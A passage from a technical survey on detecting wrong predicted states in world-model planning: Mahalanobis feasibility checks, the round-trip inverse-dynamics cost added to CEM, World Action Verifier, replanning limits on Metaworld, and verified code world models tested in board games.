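The distance between the pairs is a Mahalanobis distance. The current state is the same in both pairs, so only the difference between the real and predicted next states counts. The formula divides this difference by roughly how much the next state normally varies given the current one. If a number in the latent state normally varies by 0.1, an error of 0.3 counts as 3, but if it normally varies by 1, the same error counts as 0.3. Errors therefore count more in features that usually stay the same from one step to the next, which may help the rule detect a misplaced sword.

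The real and predicted states must also lead to similar estimates of reward, value and discount. This check can distinguish states that look alike but have different consequences, although the estimates come from DreamerV2's own networks, which may be wrong about both states. In preliminary tests, each comparison needed its own tolerance, so the user must set several thresholds.

The adapted evaluator barely changed DreamerV2's scores on Atari games after 100,000 steps of experience. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the latent states were still changing for much of that time, which would make it hard for the evaluator to learn from them. The researchers did not have the computing power for longer runs.

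They also had no ground truth for Atari, so they compared the evaluator's distances with the number of steps between states in recorded and imagined sequences. The two roughly agreed. In imagined sequences, for example, the evaluator judged a state ten steps ahead to be about ten steps away. This could be because the imagined states were accurate, or because the evaluator accepted inaccurate ones.

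## Can the planned actions or the real outcome expose a wrong state?

Zhao and colleagues' feasibility evaluator can accept a mispredicted state because it doesn't use the planned action. A planner can also test whether that action fits the predicted change. Tian and colleagues add such a test, the round-trip check, to the planner's cost function. The check doesn't need a new world model or a real outcome.

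### From actions to states and back

The check uses an inverse-dynamics model, a network that infers from two successive states the action that led from one to the other. It works as follows:

1. Before planning, encode the images in the world model's training data and train the inverse-dynamics model g on pairs of consecutive states.
2. In each round of CEM, roll out every candidate in the world model as usual.
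3. Apply g to each pair of consecutive predicted states to infer the actions between them.
4. Measure how far the inferred actions are from the planned ones.
5. Add this mismatch to the predicted cost, and choose the elites by the total.

The world models in these tests predict one state for every block of five actions. If a plan has H blocks, aₜ is one block and s(aₜ) is the sum of its five actions, the mismatch is

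r(a) = (1/H) · Σ ‖g(ẑₜ, ẑₜ₊₁) − s(aₜ)‖²

and the new cost is

c(a) + β · (σ_c/σ_r) · r(a)

Here σ_c and σ_r are the standard deviations of the predicted cost and the mismatch across the round's candidates. With β = 1, one standard deviation of mismatch counts as much as one standard deviation of predicted cost.

Suppose a failing plan has a predicted cost of 0.10 and a working plan has 0.15, so CEM selects the failing one. If their mismatches are 0.8 and 0.2 and the mismatch has a total weight of 0.1, the new costs are 0.18 and 0.17, and CEM selects the working plan. The check only has to give failing plans a mismatch large enough to outweigh their lower predicted cost, so it can help without recognizing every failing plan.

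Unlike the usual cost, the mismatch covers every predicted transition, so a fault in the middle of a plan can count against the plan. The inverse-dynamics model is small and trained in 4.5 minutes for Wall and 15 minutes for Cube. The check added 0.2% to the planning time for Wall and 3.1% for Cube.

### Why the check compares sums

Two states five actions apart usually don't determine the five actions. Suppose an agent on a line moves by the size of each action. The block (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) takes it one unit to the right, and so does (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). Suppose the training data contain both even blocks like the second and blocks with a single step of 1, which is equally likely to come in any of the five positions. A network that has to guess the individual actions then does best by guessing their average, 0.2 each. Compared with the block (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), that guess has a squared error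 of

0.8² + 4 × 0.2² = 0.8

even if the world model's prediction is perfect. The even block would have no error. A check on individual actions would therefore favour evenly spread blocks for no good reason, but a check on the sum treats both blocks alike.

In general, for a block a of k actions and a guess â, the squared error splits into two parts:

‖â − a‖² = (1/k)·‖s(â) − s(a)‖² + ‖â⊥ − a⊥‖²

⊥ means that the block's average has been subtracted from each action. The last term therefore measures how the actions vary within the block, which can't be inferred from the two states. Tian and colleagues drop that term and keep the sum. On TwoRoom, their network predicted the sums with an R² of 0.96, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A network trained to predict the individual actions scored −0.04.

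This reasoning requires a block's effect to depend only on the sum of its actions. That suits an agent that moves by a set amount, but on Reacher the actions are forces on the arm's joints, and their order matters. The check raised success on Reacher only from 37% to 41%.

*ACID* (Seo, Kim and Kwak, 2026) had already added an inverse-dynamics mismatch to the planning cost. Seo, Kim and Kwak argue that the usual cost doesn't check intermediate transitions, so a predicted path can look convincing while the real one drifts away from it. Their method compares individual actions. Across four world models and six tasks, they report better planning, or equal accuracy with much less computation. Both methods compare the same thing if the world model predicts a state after every action, and differ only when a prediction covers several actions.

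Agreement between future states and actions can also help models that generate both together. *Is the Future Compatible?* (2026) reports that choosing plans by this agreement raised success on two sets of robot tasks without further training.

### What the round-trip check changed

Tian and colleagues tested CEM with no check, with a mismatch for individual actions as in ACID, and with their own mismatch. They used the same network design and data for both mismatches, so the experiment compares what the two checks measure and does not test the complete ACID method.

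| Check added to CEM | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom | Wall, replanning | Cube, replanning | TwoRoom, replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 64% | 77% | 88% | 70% | 85% |
| Individual actions | 64% | 71% | 78% | 76% | 75% | 83% |
| Sum of each block | 76% | 79% | 81% | 89% | 81% | 87% |

The gains were largest without replanning. On Wall, the check also reduced the share of solved problems that CEM later lost, from 52% to 10%. With replanning, the check added only one point on Wall, because each search stopped after 10 rounds and the agent could recover with a second plan. The first plan still succeeded 66% of the time with the check, compared with 54% without it. On Cube, the check added 11 points even with replanning.

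An older way to detect unreliable predictions is to train several models and penalize plans for which their predictions differ. Tian and colleagues tried this on Wall with the published predictor and four retrained ones. It raised success to 61%, compared with 76% for the round-trip check. One likely reason is that predictors trained on the same mislabelled data can make the same mistake. The inverse-dynamics model was trained on that data too, but the actions in CEM's failing plans were larger than the predicted states could account for, which produced a mismatch.

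The check didn't help every planner. The table includes MPPI, which averages its candidates and gives more weight to those with low costs. None of the results use replanning. The third column gives the share of solved problems that the planner later lost when it had no check.

| World model and task | Planner | Solved problems lost | Success alone | Success with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
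| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWM, Cube | MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | MPPI | 7% | 86% | 80% |
| JEPA-WM, PushT | CEM | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM, PushT | CEM | 0% | 92% | 88% |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | CEM | 0% | 100% | 92% |

Across 14 settings, the planners that lost more solved problems gained more from the check, with a rank correlation of 0.85. When a planner already ranks plans well, errors in the inverse-dynamics model can only make the ranking worse. Tian and colleagues recommend first measuring the losses on about 50 problems, and not adding the check to planners that already work well. Measuring the losses requires executing every round's plan from the same starting state, which is easy in a simulator but difficult on a robot.

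### Wrong predictions that fit their actions

The check compares a prediction with the planned actions, not with the real outcome. Suppose an agent stands next to a wall and plans to move five units to the right. The model wrongly predicts that the agent passes through the wall and ends up five units to the right. An inverse-dynamics model that measures the agent's displacement will infer a movement of five units, so the mismatch with the plan is zero even though the real agent is still next to the wall.

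The check can also miss errors in anything the action doesn't directly control. In Thakkar and colleagues' experiment, the dense model predicted that boxes would slide 5 to 10 cm with nothing touching them. If the predicted robot moved as planned, an inverse-dynamics model could infer the action from the robot alone, and the false movement of the box would not affect the mismatch.

Recovering actions accurately doesn't make a path valid either, because an inverse-dynamics model returns an action for any two states, even if no action leads from one to the other. *Latent Geometry Beyond Search* (2026) describes a model that recovered actions from real consecutive states with an R² of 0.993. The researchers then drew a straight line between the latent states of the start and the goal and used the model to infer the actions along it, but this planned poorly. They concluded that the hard part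 was finding a valid path between distant states, not recovering actions from a good path.

The inverse-dynamics model's errors are also likely to be worst where a check is most useful. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) points out that when such models infer missing action labels, their errors accumulate at the edges of the training data. A planner that searches beyond that data will query the model there too.

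The usual training method adds another blind spot. Lee, Suh and Lee (2026), in *Learning World Models through Contrastive Identification of Actions*, note that a network trained to minimize squared error learns only the average action for each pair of states. Suppose the possible actions are −2, −1, 1 and 2, all equally likely, and the next state reveals only the size of the action. The average is 0 for either size, so the network always outputs 0. A planned action of 2 would then produce the same mismatch whether the predicted state fits a size of 1 or 2. They instead train a model to pick out the real action from plausible alternatives, which uses the information that averaging discards. They do this to improve the world model's latent states, not to check plans.

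### Testing the state and the action separately

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Verifier*, split a prediction into two questions. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a next state s′ after state s and action a satisfies

p(s′ | s, a) ∝ p(s′ | s) · p(a | s, s′)

The factor p(s′ | s) measures how plausible s′ is as a successor to s, whatever the action. A good estimate would be low for impossible states and for states that the agent can't reach from s. It would also be low for a box that slides by itself, which the round-trip check may miss. The factor p(a | s, s′) measures how well the action explains the change, so it can expose mispredicted states.

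Learning plausibility doesn't require action labels, so the system can use ordinary videos, which are far more plentiful than robot recordings. For the action, it trains an inverse-dynamics model with a learned mask that hides irrelevant parts of the state. To estimate where the world model is wrong, the system then takes these steps:

1. Generate several plausible future states.
2. Infer an action that should lead to each one.
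3. Run each action through the world model.
4. Measure the distance between the generated state and the world model's prediction.

The round-trip check runs the world model first. Liu and colleagues argue that this order is fragile when robot data is scarce, because a bad prediction may be so unlike real states that the inverse-dynamics model fails on it too. In their order, the inverse-dynamics model receives only generated states that should be plausible.

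They also analyse when inferring an action is easier than predicting a state. In a simple linear system, the world model's expected squared error exceeds that of the inverse-dynamics model by at least a factor that includes

(d_s + d_a)/(2d_z) · d_s/d_a

where d_s is the number of values in the state, d_a the number in the action and d_z the number of state values needed to infer the action. With 40, 2 and 4, this comes to 105. Other terms depend on noise and the amount of data, but the advantage grows with the size of the state as long as the action affects only a small part of it.

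Results from a grid-world experiment were consistent with this. The researchers trained both models in rooms with 6 objects and tested them in rooms with up to 14. The world model's accuracy fell quickly as the number of objects rose, while the inverse-dynamics model's stayed stable. This is encouraging for checks in richer environments, but the mask that makes the action easy to infer also hides errors in the rest of the scene.

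In World Action Verifier, the agent carries out the action with the largest disagreement and adds the real outcome to the training data. The method doesn't filter plans. In the grid world, choosing actions this way reduced prediction errors about as well as choosing them by the world model's true error. Liu and colleagues report that, across nine simulated tasks, the world model needed half as much data and policies trained with it improved by more than 22%. They did not measure how many wrong states in a plan the method would catch.

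### What real observations can correct

*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) measures how much replanning from real observations helps on 16 Metaworld tasks. An expert needs 16 to 53 control steps of two actions each to complete these tasks. The main planner used CEM with a world model built on V-JEPA 2.1 and predicted five control steps ahead.

The planner scored each candidate plan by the smallest distance to the target at any predicted step, not just the last. So one wrong intermediate state that resembles the target can give the plan a good score.

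| Target | Steps predicted | Real observations | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image of the completed task | 5 | Only at the start | 23% |
| Image of the completed task | 5 | After every step | 30% |
| Image of the completed task | 30 | Only at the start | 36% |
| Image of the completed task | 30, with fewer candidates | After every step | 47% |
| Image of the completed task | 30 | After every step | 52% |
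| Expert subgoals 5 steps ahead | 5 | After every step | 76% |

Observing every real outcome raised success by only 7 points with 5-step rollouts but by 16 points with 30-step rollouts. Part of the benefit of longer rollouts came from extra computation. The 47% result used the same amount of computation as the 30% one because the planner compared 17 candidates per round instead of 100.

Nearby subgoals helped most, but the world model still mattered. In a smaller comparison, an untrained predictor with the same kind of subgoals succeeded in only 0.8% of episodes. With nearby subgoals, the robot also didn't need to observe every step. On four tasks similar to the training tasks, success stayed above 90% when the robot observed the real state only once every ten control steps, but planning failed when it observed once every 25.

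The subgoals came from an expert's successful run of the same episode, so they were all real states on a path that worked. Without an expert, a generator would have to propose the subgoals, and some could be impossible or unreachable.

### Failures with perfect predictions

Alrasheed and colleagues then replaced the world model with the simulator, so every predicted state was correct. They kept the planning horizon at five steps and changed only the distance to the target.

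| Target distance | Success with the world model | Success with the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 76% | 92% |
| 20 steps | 40% | 41% |

No check for hallucinated states could prevent the simulator's failures, because the simulator produced no hallucinated states. The failures came from the cost function, which rewarded closeness to the target instead of progress towards it. A robot may have to move its gripper away from the target position to pick up an object, and a five-step rollout may show only this detour. When the target is far beyond the rollout, good and bad candidates can also end at about the same distance from it.

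The table roughly shows how much planning could gain from better predictions. The difference between the world model and the simulator is 16 points for near targets but only one point for distant ones. The comparison isn't exact, because the simulator's planner measured the true distances of the hand and objects, while the world model's planner compared latent states.

On eight tasks with targets 20 steps ahead, extending the rollout from 5 to 20 steps without extra computation raised the success rate from 17% to 29% with the world model and from 4% to 46% with the simulator. The world model gained less, possibly because errors built up over its longer rollouts. A short rollout may not show which plan makes progress, but a long one gives the model more chances to predict a wrong state.

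### World models written as code

A program can replace the learned predictor if the state is a list of facts and someone can describe the rules. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) give a language model the rules in plain language and ask it to write a program that computes the next state. They accept the program if it runs without breaking stated constraints on the state. A second language model can also review it.

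In three small simulated worlds, such as a queue of patients waiting for treatment, the accepted programs matched the true state at every step of all 24 rollouts, each 20 steps long. A language model that predicted each next state from the same rules made at least one mistake in every rollout. The researchers generated only one program per world, and a correct program gets every rollout right, so the 24 successes are not fully independent. The researchers also report that planning worked better with the programs than with the language model's predictions.

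Passing the acceptance test doesn't prove that a program's rules are right. When a smaller language model wrote the programs, all of them passed, but none handled every case correctly. A program with a wrong rule makes the same mistake each time the rule applies, and the result can still satisfy every constraint.

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) applies a stricter test, accepting a program only if it exactly reproduces every transition in a sample of randomly played games. A planner then uses the program to search for good moves. In Connect Four, the planner won 29 of 30 games against the language model that had written the program, with the language model choosing its moves directly.

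Random games can miss rules that matter in skilled play. Aguilar Martín took a small chess-like game and added a rule that if both generals survive to the move limit, the player with more pieces wins. This decided about 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between planners. A program without the rule would predict a draw in those positions. If a rule affects a share r of random games, the chance that N random games never reveal it is

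(1 − r)ᴺ

With r = 0.0253 and 40 games, this is 36%. Reducing it to 1% takes about 180 games, or about 46,000 for a rule that affects one random game in 10,000.

A model without the rule can therefore get a perfect score on the test. It was also correct on at least 98% of the states its planner visited. But its planner scored only 40.4% against a planner that used the true rules, counting draws as half a win, while one planner with the true rules scored 49.5% against another. The few wrong predictions were in positions that decided games.

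Language models made the same mistake when Aguilar Martín left the rule out of their instructions. Of 20 programs, 9 passed the test, and those 9 scored 34.5% on average. More examples didn't fix the problem, even when they showed the missing rule being applied.

Testing where the planner goes can be much more effective. Aguilar Martín built another game, Beacon, in which players must infer a hidden state from what they observe. A deliberately faulty model made no mistakes on 2,000 random games but lost every game it played. Replacing just one of those random games with a game played by a trusted planner exposed four errors, and the test rejected the model. This method requires a reference planner that already reaches the important positions and the true game for comparison, and a robot has no such reference for places where it has never acted.
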